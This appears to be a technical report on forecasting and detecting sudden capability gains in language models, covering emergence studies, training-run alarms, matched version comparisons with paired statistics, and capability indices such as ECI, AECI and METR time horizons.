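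In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the school mathematics test GSM8K and a Chinese counterpart of each), all three models stayed at chance until their loss had fallen to about 2.2.

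The bend in the curve remained when Du and colleagues scored the two examination benchmarks by the probability of the correct answer instead of right-or-wrong marks. The Brier score, which had removed the jumps in LaMDA's results, did improve before the threshold, but it can improve without any gain in knowledge. A model that puts all its confidence in one of four options at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives each option a probability of one quarter scores 0.75, though it has no more information about which option is correct.

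So some abilities do have an onset that earlier scores would not reveal. In these experiments, though, the scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so an evaluator who tested often enough would have seen the rise in progress. The threshold of 2.2 also comes from one mixture of text and one model design, and another developer would have to find their own.

### Grokking and induction heads

Researchers have reverse-engineered a few small networks to see what happens inside them before a sudden gain. One such gain is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to solve new ones.

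In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer Transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around so that 100 plus 50 gives 37. They used 30 per cent of all possible pairs for training. The network soon answered those correctly but did badly on the rest. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

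The researchers worked out the network's method by examining it after training. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, combines the two angles and reads off the sum. It does this using five frequencies, or speeds at which the numbers go round the circle. Removing these frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else improved it slightly.

This let them construct two measures for use on earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the error when the network can use only the five key frequencies, and it falls as the general method develops. Excluded loss is the error when the network can't use those frequencies, and it rises on the training examples as the network comes to depend on the general method rather than on memory. Both changed continuously while accuracy on new pairs was still low. Accuracy rose suddenly at the end, after the general method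 had formed, as weight decay, a steady pressure towards smaller parameters, removed the memorised answers.

A test of the network's answers would therefore have shown almost no sign of the ability while it was forming. Yet Nanda and colleagues could look for the five frequencies only because they had already studied the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers usually derive a progress measure from a completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Such a measure can warn of a gain as it happens in the next training run of the same kind, but not in the first.

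A better-known abrupt change occurs in language models and involves attention heads, the components of a Transformer that pass on information from earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines induction heads, which are attention heads that complete repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Clarissa Dalloway" and "Clarissa" comes up again, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely as the next word.

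The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head adds a record of the preceding token to each token. In the later layer, an induction head attends to a token whose record matches the current token and copies the token it finds. A one-layer model can't form the mechanism because the induction head needs the previous-token head's output.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 Transformers through training. In every model size with more than one layer, induction heads formed quickly, early in training, while the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the training loss. When the researchers altered the design in a way that shifted when induction heads could form, the improvement shifted too. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced the ability.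 The evidence for large models is mainly correlational, so the researchers present the claim that induction heads account for most of this ability as a hypothesis.

Most abilities leave no such bump, because the loss averages over everything a model predicts. Baherwani and colleagues trained a small Transformer on an artificial task and plotted the loss for each output separately, and each loss dropped abruptly at its own time. If a model learns thousands of skills instead of a few, the average could fall smoothly even if the model learned each one suddenly.

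### Chance differences between runs

A training run also depends on its seed, the number the software uses to generate the random starting parameters and make other random choices. Baherwani and colleagues compared ten seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 9, then from 1 to 8, and the model had to continue with 9.

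At the smaller sizes, some seeds never learned to do this. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds did, but at different points in training. Larger models learned earlier on average. Harsh scoring can't explain the jumps, because the researchers measured the probability that a model gave to the correct token. This probability stayed very small and then rose sharply between neighbouring checkpoints.

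They also found a likely cause. They took the attention patterns of 16 heads (which parts of the text each head attends to) from the first checkpoint that had the ability, and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. This alone recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier model already had most of what it needed apart from the right attention patterns.

These were elementary skills, and the researchers tested each on a single prompt. Performance on different prompts for the same skill jumped at different times, so a benchmark with hundreds of questions would probably show a smoother rise.

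In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. The share of successful runs rose gradually as models grew, but anyone who trained only one model per size might see a smooth curve or a sudden leap, depending on the seeds.

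Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so one study approximated this with 80 copies of a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. The researchers randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each copy, then continued training it on news text mixed with 10 per cent MMLU questions. One group of copies scored near zero because they never learned to give an answer in the required form. The rest scored at least 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Copies of a model three times as large consistently reached about that level or better. This is weaker evidence than 80 independent runs would provide, and much of the split reflects whether copies learned the answer format rather than whether they knew the subject.

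The clusters make the average score misleading as a forecast. Suppose seven of ten small runs learn a task and score about 80 per cent, while three score zero. The average is 56, which no run came near. A forecast of 56, plus or minus 10, will be wrong whether or not the next run learns the task. Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting the probability that a run learns the task and, separately, its score if it does. The probability estimate is still rough, because seven successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 35 to 93 per cent.

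A developer who trains one flagship model sees only one draw from this distribution. If an ability appears earlier than forecast, the recipe may be better than expected or the seed may have been lucky, and the developer can't tell which from that run alone.

### Fine-tuning a weak checkpoint

Fine-tuning a checkpoint on a task can give early warning of a sudden gain. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that a model performing at chance on a task often does better after fine-tuning on examples of it. The more examples they used, the weaker the model that could show the ability. They made a forecast by extrapolating this trend from many examples to almost none.

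They described the score at a given loss L as

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B.

B is the score before the ability appears, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A is how steeply it rises after that. With D fine-tuning examples, they modelled the starting point as

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are numbers to estimate from the data. A forecaster fine-tunes several checkpoints on different amounts of data, fits both formulas together, and then sets D to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains. The result is the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

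To test the method, they fitted it to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model that showed almost none of the ability, then used 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find where the ability actually began. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of that point. A nat is a unit of loss, and a difference of 0.1 changes the typical probability of the right token by about 10 per cent. The forecasts succeeded on all four benchmarks.

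They then withheld the more advanced checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, the ability appeared only after 4.3 times the training computation of the strongest checkpoint in the fit. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA (a test of grammatical judgement) and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA (a test of everyday reasoning).

During a single model's training run, computation grows in proportion to the number of steps. If these factors carried over to a single run, an ability that appears at the very end could be forecast 23 per cent of the way through with a factor of 4.3, but not until 53 per cent with a factor of 1.9. Both figures are best cases, since they count from the earliest successful forecast. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, and someone using the method during a run would not know which to trust. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding performance from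 much further ahead, but only on problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve.

Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, a programming benchmark called APPS, on which every LLaMA 2 model scored close to zero. They forecast that the ability would appear at around 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion, so they could not check the forecast.

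The method needs training examples for the ability in question, and it may work less well for agents that have to combine many skills. It is also unclear why the method works. Fine-tuning may speed up a change that further training would have brought anyway, or it may bring out an ability the checkpoint already has. In the second case, anyone who can fine-tune the model can already get it to use that ability.

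### Alarms inside the network

Howe tested the other source of warning, a precursor inside the network, the way one would test a weather forecast. The precursor was the previous-token head, and the ability it was meant to predict was copying repeated text, which depends on induction heads. The models were tiny two-layer Transformers trained on an artificial language, and all the work ran on a single consumer graphics card.

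Thirty training runs differed only in their random seeds. The alarm went off when a score for the previous-token head reached 0.10. The ability counted as present when a model predicted repeated text better by at least 2 nats at two tests in a row. An improvement of 2 nats makes the right token about seven times as probable. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off before then in every run, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15 per cent of the training done by the time the ability appeared.

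For comparison, Howe looked for the best alarm based on training loss. It ranked the runs from earliest to latest equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.977 for both alarms. But its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it went off after the ability had appeared. A rule can rank runs almost perfectly even if it only detects the change as it happens.

To check whether the alarm would also go off when no ability was coming, Howe trained ten models on the same language without repeated passages, so that copying would not help. The alarm did not go off in any of them. Each token in this language depends only on the one before it, which is the token the model is reading when it predicts the next. A previous-token head would look one token further back, which helps only if the text contains repetition.

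Howe then built a trap language, in which that earlier token does help to predict the next one, whether or not anything repeats. In ten runs where induction heads could not form, the previous-token head formed anyway, and the alarm went off in all ten. A developer who had tested the alarm only in the simple language would have trusted it, unaware that it could give these false alarms.

Howe fixed this by requiring both the previous-token head and some early improvement in copying to appear at the same test. This combination gave no false alarms in each language's ten blocked runs, and in the trap language it had a median lead of 1,900 steps. Across all his experiments, Howe reports no false alarms from the appropriate rule in 33 blocked runs, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9 per cent.

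The lead time between the alarm and the ability depended on the training settings. A fixed forecast that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm was correct for all 10 runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 with a new language. But when Howe halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, the lead time grew to 2.27 times its former length. The alarm's relative position was more consistent, typically coming 84 per cent of the way to the ability over 80 runs. Howe found this pattern after the fact, then confirmed it on just five runs with new settings.

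### Setting up an alarm

These experiments suggest a procedure that even developers of models far larger than Howe's could use. The first step is to fix a definition of the event, such as a score of 30 per cent on a particular test at two checkpoints in a row. Howe first set the threshold at half of each run's maximum score, but developers don't know the maximum during training, and one unusually high score late in a run could raise the threshold and change the recorded date of the event.

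The developer then trains a set of small models from different seeds and records both the candidate precursor and the ability. The developer also trains control models that can't form the ability, because the data that teach it or a part of the network it needs has been removed. In some of these control runs, the precursor should be useful for another reason, so that it may form without the ability. The control runs are needed to measure false alarms. A long lead time isn't enough to show that an alarm is useful, since an alarm that goes off at the first step of every run would have the longest lead time possible.

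For that reason the developer should report the lead time and the false-alarm rate together, and fix the threshold before the run that matters. Tests also have to be close enough together to catch the precursor before the ability appears. If an alarm comes 84 per cent of the way to an ability, an evaluator who tests at step 10,000 has to test again by about step 11,900, or by about step 11,100 to allow for the shortest leads Howe observed.

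The procedure depends on knowing a precursor, and nobody has found one for most dangerous abilities. Full-size control runs would also cost about as much as the flagship model, so in practice the developer would have to calibrate on smaller models and assume the result carries over. That assumption needs checking whenever the training recipe changes. In Howe's experiments with grokking, the monitor best at avoiding false alarms gave a median warning of 10,400 steps under familiar conditions, but stopped giving useful warning when the training method changed.

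## Comparing a new version with the old one

Evaluators can run the finished model through the test named in the forecast. To measure its gain, they also need a score for its predecessor, and the published score may not be comparable. The developer may have used a different harness or a smaller token budget, or someone may have corrected the test since. It is safest to rerun the old version alongside the new one.

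### Matching the conditions

A fair comparison takes six steps:

1. Use the same tasks, answer key and scoring code for both versions.
2. Use the same harness and the same tools.
3. Set the same limits on tokens, actions and time, and check which limit actually stops each version.
4. Allow the same number of attempts per task, and combine them into a score by the same rule.
5. Put equal effort into eliciting both versions, for instance by trying the same list of prompts and settings on each.
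6. Keep the result of every attempt at every task, because the statistics need more than the totals.

The number of attempts can matter a great deal. A model that solves a task on 10 per cent of its attempts has a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts.

Limits on time and turns need checking because the same limit can affect two versions differently. In ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, models try to exploit 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), a report published with the model, describes using the test with a limit of 300 turns per attempt. Anthropic raised the time limit from 5 to 12 hours so that models set to think for longer would still reach the turn limit before the time limit.

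Anthropic also ran ExploitBench with and without an automatic prompt to keep trying, sent whenever a model stopped early. With the prompt, Opus 5 averaged 10.14 of the test's 16 steps towards a working exploit, and another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, averaged 10.80, a difference of 0.66 steps. Opus 5 averaged 9.62 without the prompt, so comparing that score with Mythos 5's prompted score would give a difference of 1.18 steps.

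Testing a new version can also uncover mistakes in the old one's scores. While testing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that its software had limited models to a context of 200,000 tokens, even those that could handle a million. (The context is the text a model can take into account at once.) Anthropic therefore retested the older Claude Opus 4.6 and published the updated scores in its system card for Mythos Preview (2026).

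Even under identical conditions, a test may elicit more of one version's ability than the other's. One task in the same card is to speed up a kernel, a low-level program for an AI chip. With the standard harness, Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster and Mythos Preview made it 399 times faster. But Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster with an experimental harness, more than double its standard result, so the apparent doubling between versions may overstate the gain. Checking this would require Mythos Preview's result on the experimental harness too. These scores are also best results, which depend partly on luck and the number of tries. With the standard harness, the even older Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4.6 by making the kernel 252 times faster.

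### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions that measures how efficiently a model plays compared with people. On the same day, the foundation behind the benchmark published two scores, 99.9 and 62.7 per cent, obtained using different harnesses.

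ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize ran the model with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

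| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings and different harnesses. At equal effort, runs with the Provider Adapter harness scored higher than runs with the Standard harness, by 36 points at the max setting, 45 at high and about 80 at low. Changing the effort setting made a large difference with the Standard harness and hardly any with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every setting.

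According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released about two months earlier. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The gain on that harness is therefore 55 points rather than 92, which is still very large.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) had already explained why the harness mattered so much. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent,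 with about a sixth of the output tokens.

OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the same settings as its products. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats all developers alike, and now reports results from both. When comparing versions, a generic harness can hide the abilities of a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning, while a developer's own harness may improve between versions, and that improvement can be mistaken for a gain in the model.

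Evaluators can separate the effect of the new version from the effect of the harness by running both versions on both harnesses. For Sol and Astra, three of the four scores are 7.8, 62.7 and 99.9. OpenAI's score of 38.3 for Sol can't be used as the fourth because it comes from a different set of games.

Comparisons between versions should also account for tools. In another harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote maze solvers and planning programs for individual games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

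### Pairing the results task by task

Even under matched conditions, a new version can beat the old one by luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of similar questions that nobody sees. Another draw would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error is the typical size of that variation, and for a test marked right or wrong it is

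SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of questions solved and n the number of questions.

Suppose the old version solves 300 of 500 tasks, or 60 per cent, and the new version solves 330, or 66 per cent. The standard errors are 2.19 and 2.12 percentage points. If the two results came from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.19² + 2.12²), or 3.05 points. The gain of 6 points would then be about 2 standard errors, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from just above 0 to about 12 points.

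But both versions attempted the same 500 tasks, and the individual results contain more information than the totals:

| | New version solves | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version solves** | 270 | 30 |
| **Old version fails** | 60 | 140 |

The paired method that Miller recommends starts from the difference on each task, which is +1 if only the new version solves it, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. The average is (60 − 30)/500, again 6 points. The variance of the differences is (60 + 30)/500 − 0.06², or 0.176, so their standard deviation is 0.42. Dividing by the square root of 500 gives a standard error of 1.88 points. The gain is now about 3.2 standard errors, with an interval from 2.3 to 9.7 points. If the versions were equally good, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 700 comparisons, compared with once in 20 under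 the unpaired method.

Pairing works because two versions of a system usually find the same tasks hard, so a lucky draw of easy tasks raises both scores and cancels out of the difference. Pairing helps little when the versions find different tasks hard. Suppose the new version had solved 130 tasks that the old one failed, and the old one had solved 100 that the new one failed. The totals would still be 330 and 300, but the paired standard error would be 3.02 points and the gain would again be about 2 standard errors. A reader who has only the two percentages can't tell these cases apart. Miller therefore asks developers to publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two sets of scores.

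The 30 tasks that only the old version solved are weak evidence that the new one has lost any capability. Model outputs are partly random, so a version that solves a task half the time will often pass on one run and fail on the next. Running each task several times reduces this noise. If success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, running each task twice cuts the variance of a version's score by a third, and running it four times cuts the variance by half. More runs can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks. Evaluators should average the results for each task before they calculate the standard error, because five runs of one task are not equivalent to single runs of five different tasks.

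Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, to reduce noise, since this changes the behaviour under test and can make the scores noisier. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true/false questions. At zero temperature the model always gives its more likely answer, so every question scores either 0 or 1. The variance between questions triples, and repeating the questions cannot reduce it.

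### Clusters and the smallest detectable gain

The calculation so far assumes that the tasks are independent, but many tests contain groups of related questions. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error of a Claude model's score was three times the naive figure on DROP and nearly twice the naive figure on MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics problems in several languages.

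In the invented comparison, suppose the 500 tasks come from 50 software projects, ten from each, and the differences within a project have a correlation of 0.2. With clusters of equal size, the variance of the estimated gain is multiplied by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8. The standard error rises from 1.88 to 3.14 points, so the gain is 1.9 standard errors instead of 3.2. An evaluator who ignored the grouping by project would be far too confident that the new version is better.

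Before running a test, evaluators can work out whether it is large enough. If v is the variance of the differences between the two versions on each task, the smallest gain that a test of n independent tasks will usually detect is

δ = (z₁ + z₂)√(v/n).

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and z₂ is 0.84 if the test should detect a real gain of size δ 80 per cent of the time. With the variance of 0.176 from the example, this gives:

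| Number of tasks | Detectable gain, independent tasks | Detectable gain, clustered as above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.8 points | 19.7 points |
| 500 | 5.3 points | 8.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.7 points | 6.2 points |
| 2,000 | 2.6 points | 4.4 points |
| 5,000 | 1.7 points | 2.8 points |

Halving the detectable gain takes four times as many tasks. Miller's own example uses a lower variance, one ninth, and needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point gain. Collecting more answers per question also reduces the detectable gain. In an example with 198 questions, going from one answer to ten reduces it from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

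A small test can easily miss a real gain. With 100 independent tasks and the variance above, a test would miss a true improvement of 8 points about half the time. So "no significant difference" on such a test is weak evidence that the new version is no more capable than the old one.

How well a test detects gains depends on the difficulty of its questions as well as their number. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the tradeoff in writing a test of 1,000 questions. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test detects small gains at that level and little elsewhere. Varying the difficulty widely covers a larger range of ability, but leaves few questions at each level and makes the results noisier.

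### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Developers usually report results on many benchmarks, and counting wins is a poor way to combine them. In a hypothetical example from Miller, one model beats another on two of three tests, but the only difference too large to attribute to chance is on the third test, where the other model scores higher.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines benchmarks by estimating their difficulty. It comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results. The method is set out by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give every model m an ability C and every benchmark b a difficulty D, and assume that

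score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

This is the curve from item response theory, applied to a model's score on a whole benchmark instead of to a single answer. The slope α depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. When the curve is steep, a small rise in ability takes models from failing to near-perfect scores, so, as Epoch AI notes, the benchmark saturates quickly.

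The method can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that shared tests and models connect them. Suppose all slopes are 1 and there are three tests:

| | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 88% | 50% | not run |
| **New model** | not run | 88% | 50% |

If the difficulty of the middle test is set at 0, the old version's ability is also 0, because it scores 50 per cent on that test. The new version scores 88 per cent on it, which is σ(2), so its ability is 2. The hard test's difficulty must also be 2, because the new version scores 50 per cent on it. The model predicts that the old version would score about 12 per cent on the hard test and the new version 98 per cent on the easy one.

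Without the middle test, the data would fit equally well with the new model's ability at 2, 5 or 50, because the estimated difficulty of the hard test could rise with it. When the middle test is the only link, any error in it shifts every estimate beyond it. If a better harness had raised the new model's score on the middle test from 88 to 95 per cent, the model's estimated ability would rise from 2 to about 2.9, and the estimated difficulty of the hard test would rise too. The estimate for any later model linked through the hard test would then contain the same error.

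In real data, shared benchmarks link many models, but many scores are missing. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, after dropping models with three or fewer benchmarks. The gaps aren't random, as the Stanford AIMS Lab points out, and newer models tend to be more capable. If evaluators stop running old tests on new models, fewer shared tests will link the generations. Epoch ran some of the tests itself under consistent conditions, but the scores it collected from elsewhere generally come from different harnesses.

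The formula also doesn't fix the zero point or the size of a unit. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public ECI uses more readable numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI uses GPT-5 mini at medium effort to illustrate what a value means in practice. Its ECI is about 142, and it scored 78 per cent on a set of mock mathematics olympiad problems but 19 per cent on the much harder FrontierMath.

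A single number can't represent every strength. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its ability score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. A gain in only one field will therefore move the index less than it moves the score on a test in that field. The general factor may also reflect more than ability. Kearns argues that factors extracted from tables of benchmark scores are often stand-ins for model size.

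### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic tracks its own models with a modified ECI called the AECI. According to the Mythos Preview card, the fit covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic counts each configuration of a model separately, for example with and without step-by-step reasoning.

AECI and ECI scores are not comparable, even when they are close. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 5 an ECI of 161.6, with a 90 per cent interval from 158.9 to 164.7. Anthropic gives it an AECI of 162.1, with a 95 per cent interval from 158.0 to 167.3. Both scales put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, but sharing one point doesn't make their units the same size. The scales also use different benchmarks, and only a few evaluations and models connect Anthropic's internal results to Epoch's data.

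Two AECI scores are comparable only if they come from the same fit. Anthropic adds evaluations over time and recalculates every score, so a model's AECI shifts slightly from one card to the next. A comparison of Opus 5 with Mythos 5 should therefore use the scores in the Opus 5 card, which are 162.1 for Opus 5 and 161.3 for Mythos 5. Anthropic calls these scores statistically indistinguishable.

Anthropic gets its intervals by refitting the statistical model 100 times, each time on a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks. These intervals may be too narrow because, for a simple average, the spread of results across such subsets is only about half the true standard error. Refitting also can't expose a bias in the whole collection, and Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. Another reasonable selection could have raised or lowered Mythos Preview's score. Most of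 the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so few of them helped to determine its score.

An evaluator could use pairing here too, by calculating the difference between the two versions within each refit and reporting the spread of those differences. A subset of benchmarks that favours both versions equally would not affect the differences.

A model can gain little on the index and still improve greatly elsewhere. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, discusses an internal model that was only 1.5 AECI points ahead but improved greatly on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic had chosen not to give the model a wide range of general skills.

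### Time horizons

The other common scale is METR's, which rates tasks by the time a skilled person needs for them. A model's success rate usually falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve of the form

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the human time for a task and β the steepness. The remaining quantity, h, is the time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. In effect this is the item response model with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

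A model with a four-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 solves 65 per cent of two-hour tasks and 35 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80 per cent success is only about 48 minutes, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work reliably for four hours. Nor does it mean that the model takes that long. Because the horizon depends on the success rate chosen, anyone comparing two versions must use the same rate for both.

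Differences on this scale are ratios. Going from 15 to 30 minutes and going from two to four hours each count as one doubling. Ho and colleagues compared their ability scores with the time horizons of the same models and found a close relation, with ability explaining 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Their formula, in minutes, is

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

The estimated time is about 4 minutes for the original GPT-4, which has an ability score of 1.60, and about three hours for GPT-5, which scores 2.65. The time doubles with each 0.19 rise in ability. Individual benchmarks were usually worse predictors, with a median of 62 per cent among the 18 that had enough data.

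The evaluator still has to test both versions with the same tasks, human timings and harness, because a correction to the timings of the longest tasks could move both horizons. To calculate a confidence interval for the gain, the evaluator can draw a random sample of the tasks with replacement, fit both curves to it, record the ratio of the two horizons, and repeat the process many times. If the tasks come in families of similar problems, the evaluator should draw whole families.

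## Testing whether a gain lies outside the forecast

A matched comparison gives the size of a gain and shows how much of it could be luck. To call the gain unexpected, an evaluator must also compare it with a forecast. The two main tests check whether a single new model scores too far above the trend line through its predecessors, and whether that line has become steeper. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a well-documented case for both. Analysts have put it anywhere from less than one month to ten months ahead of trend, depending on the benchmark, the baseline and the copy of the model they used.

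### One new model against the old line

Suppose an evaluator has scores for n earlier models, released at times x₁ to xₙ, and fits a straight line to them by least squares. For a model released at time x₀ the line gives a forecast ŷ, and the prediction interval is

ŷ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²).

Here s is the scatter, or typical distance of the earlier scores from the line, and x̄ is the average release time. The multiplier t sets the interval's probability and comes from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For a 90 per cent interval, it is 2.92 with four earlier models, 1.94 with eight and 1.64 with very many. Under the root, the 1 accounts for the new model's own scatter and 1/n for uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term accounts for uncertainty about the line's slope and grows as the forecast extends further beyond the data. Without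 the 1, the formula gives the narrower confidence interval for the line.

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted such a line to the AECI scores of its eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above the line, and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points. Dividing 5.8 by 13.6 gives 0.43 years, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the line.

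Whether five months is surprising depends on the scatter. The values of s in this table are illustrative assumptions, not Anthropic's figures. The table also assumes that the eight models came out at even intervals over two years and that the new model came out two months after the last of them.

| Assumed scatter (AECI points) | 90% prediction interval | Chance of scoring at least 5.8 above the line |
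|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 2.4 | 1 in 600 |
| 1.5 | ± 3.6 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | ± 4.8 | 1 in 35 |
| 3 | ± 7.2 | 1 in 12 |

Opus 4.7 is inside the interval in every row. Mythos Preview is outside it unless the scatter exceeds about 2.4 points. Anthropic says its historical trend is steady enough that a meaningful departure should be detectable, which suggests the scatter is small.

The formula also assumes that evaluators measured the new model as precisely as the old ones, which is doubtful here because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview's score had an extra standard error of 2 points, the interval in the first row would widen from 2.4 to about 3.9 points either side, and the interval in the third row from 4.8 to about 5.5. The excess of 5.8 points would still lie outside both intervals, but only just outside the one in the third row.

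The gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview does not seem to depend on a handful of tests. For its later Claude Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic computed scores from 11 evaluations instead of the 25 it had used at earlier launches. Opus 4.7 scored 154.1 and Mythos Preview 158.3, a gap of 4.2 points. The earlier figures imply a gap of about 4.5, after allowing for the nine days between the two announcements. This is not an independent check, however, because the smaller set still consists of the same company's benchmarks.

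The release date also matters, because the line rises about 1.1 points a month. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners. *How good is Mythos?* (2026), an analysis on the blog Point Estimate, points out that analysts usually date a model from the day anyone can use it, and that developers often give a few companies access weeks earlier. Dating Mythos Preview two months later would shrink its excess from 5.8 to about 3.5 points.

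### Whether the line has become steeper

The second test computes a slope ratio. It splits the record at a breakpoint, fits one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divides the later slope by the earlier. A ratio of 1 means the pace has not changed, and a ratio of 2 means scores are rising twice as fast as before.

Anthropic introduced this measurement with Mythos Preview, placing the breakpoint at each of the three preceding models in turn and reporting ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. A web page about the method, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, gives the slopes from the legend of Anthropic's graph. The last column of the table is a separate calculation based on release dates, which assumes that the later line is an ordinary least-squares fit to the breakpoint model and its successors.

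| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio | Change in ratio if Mythos Preview's score were 1 point different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 | 0.11 |

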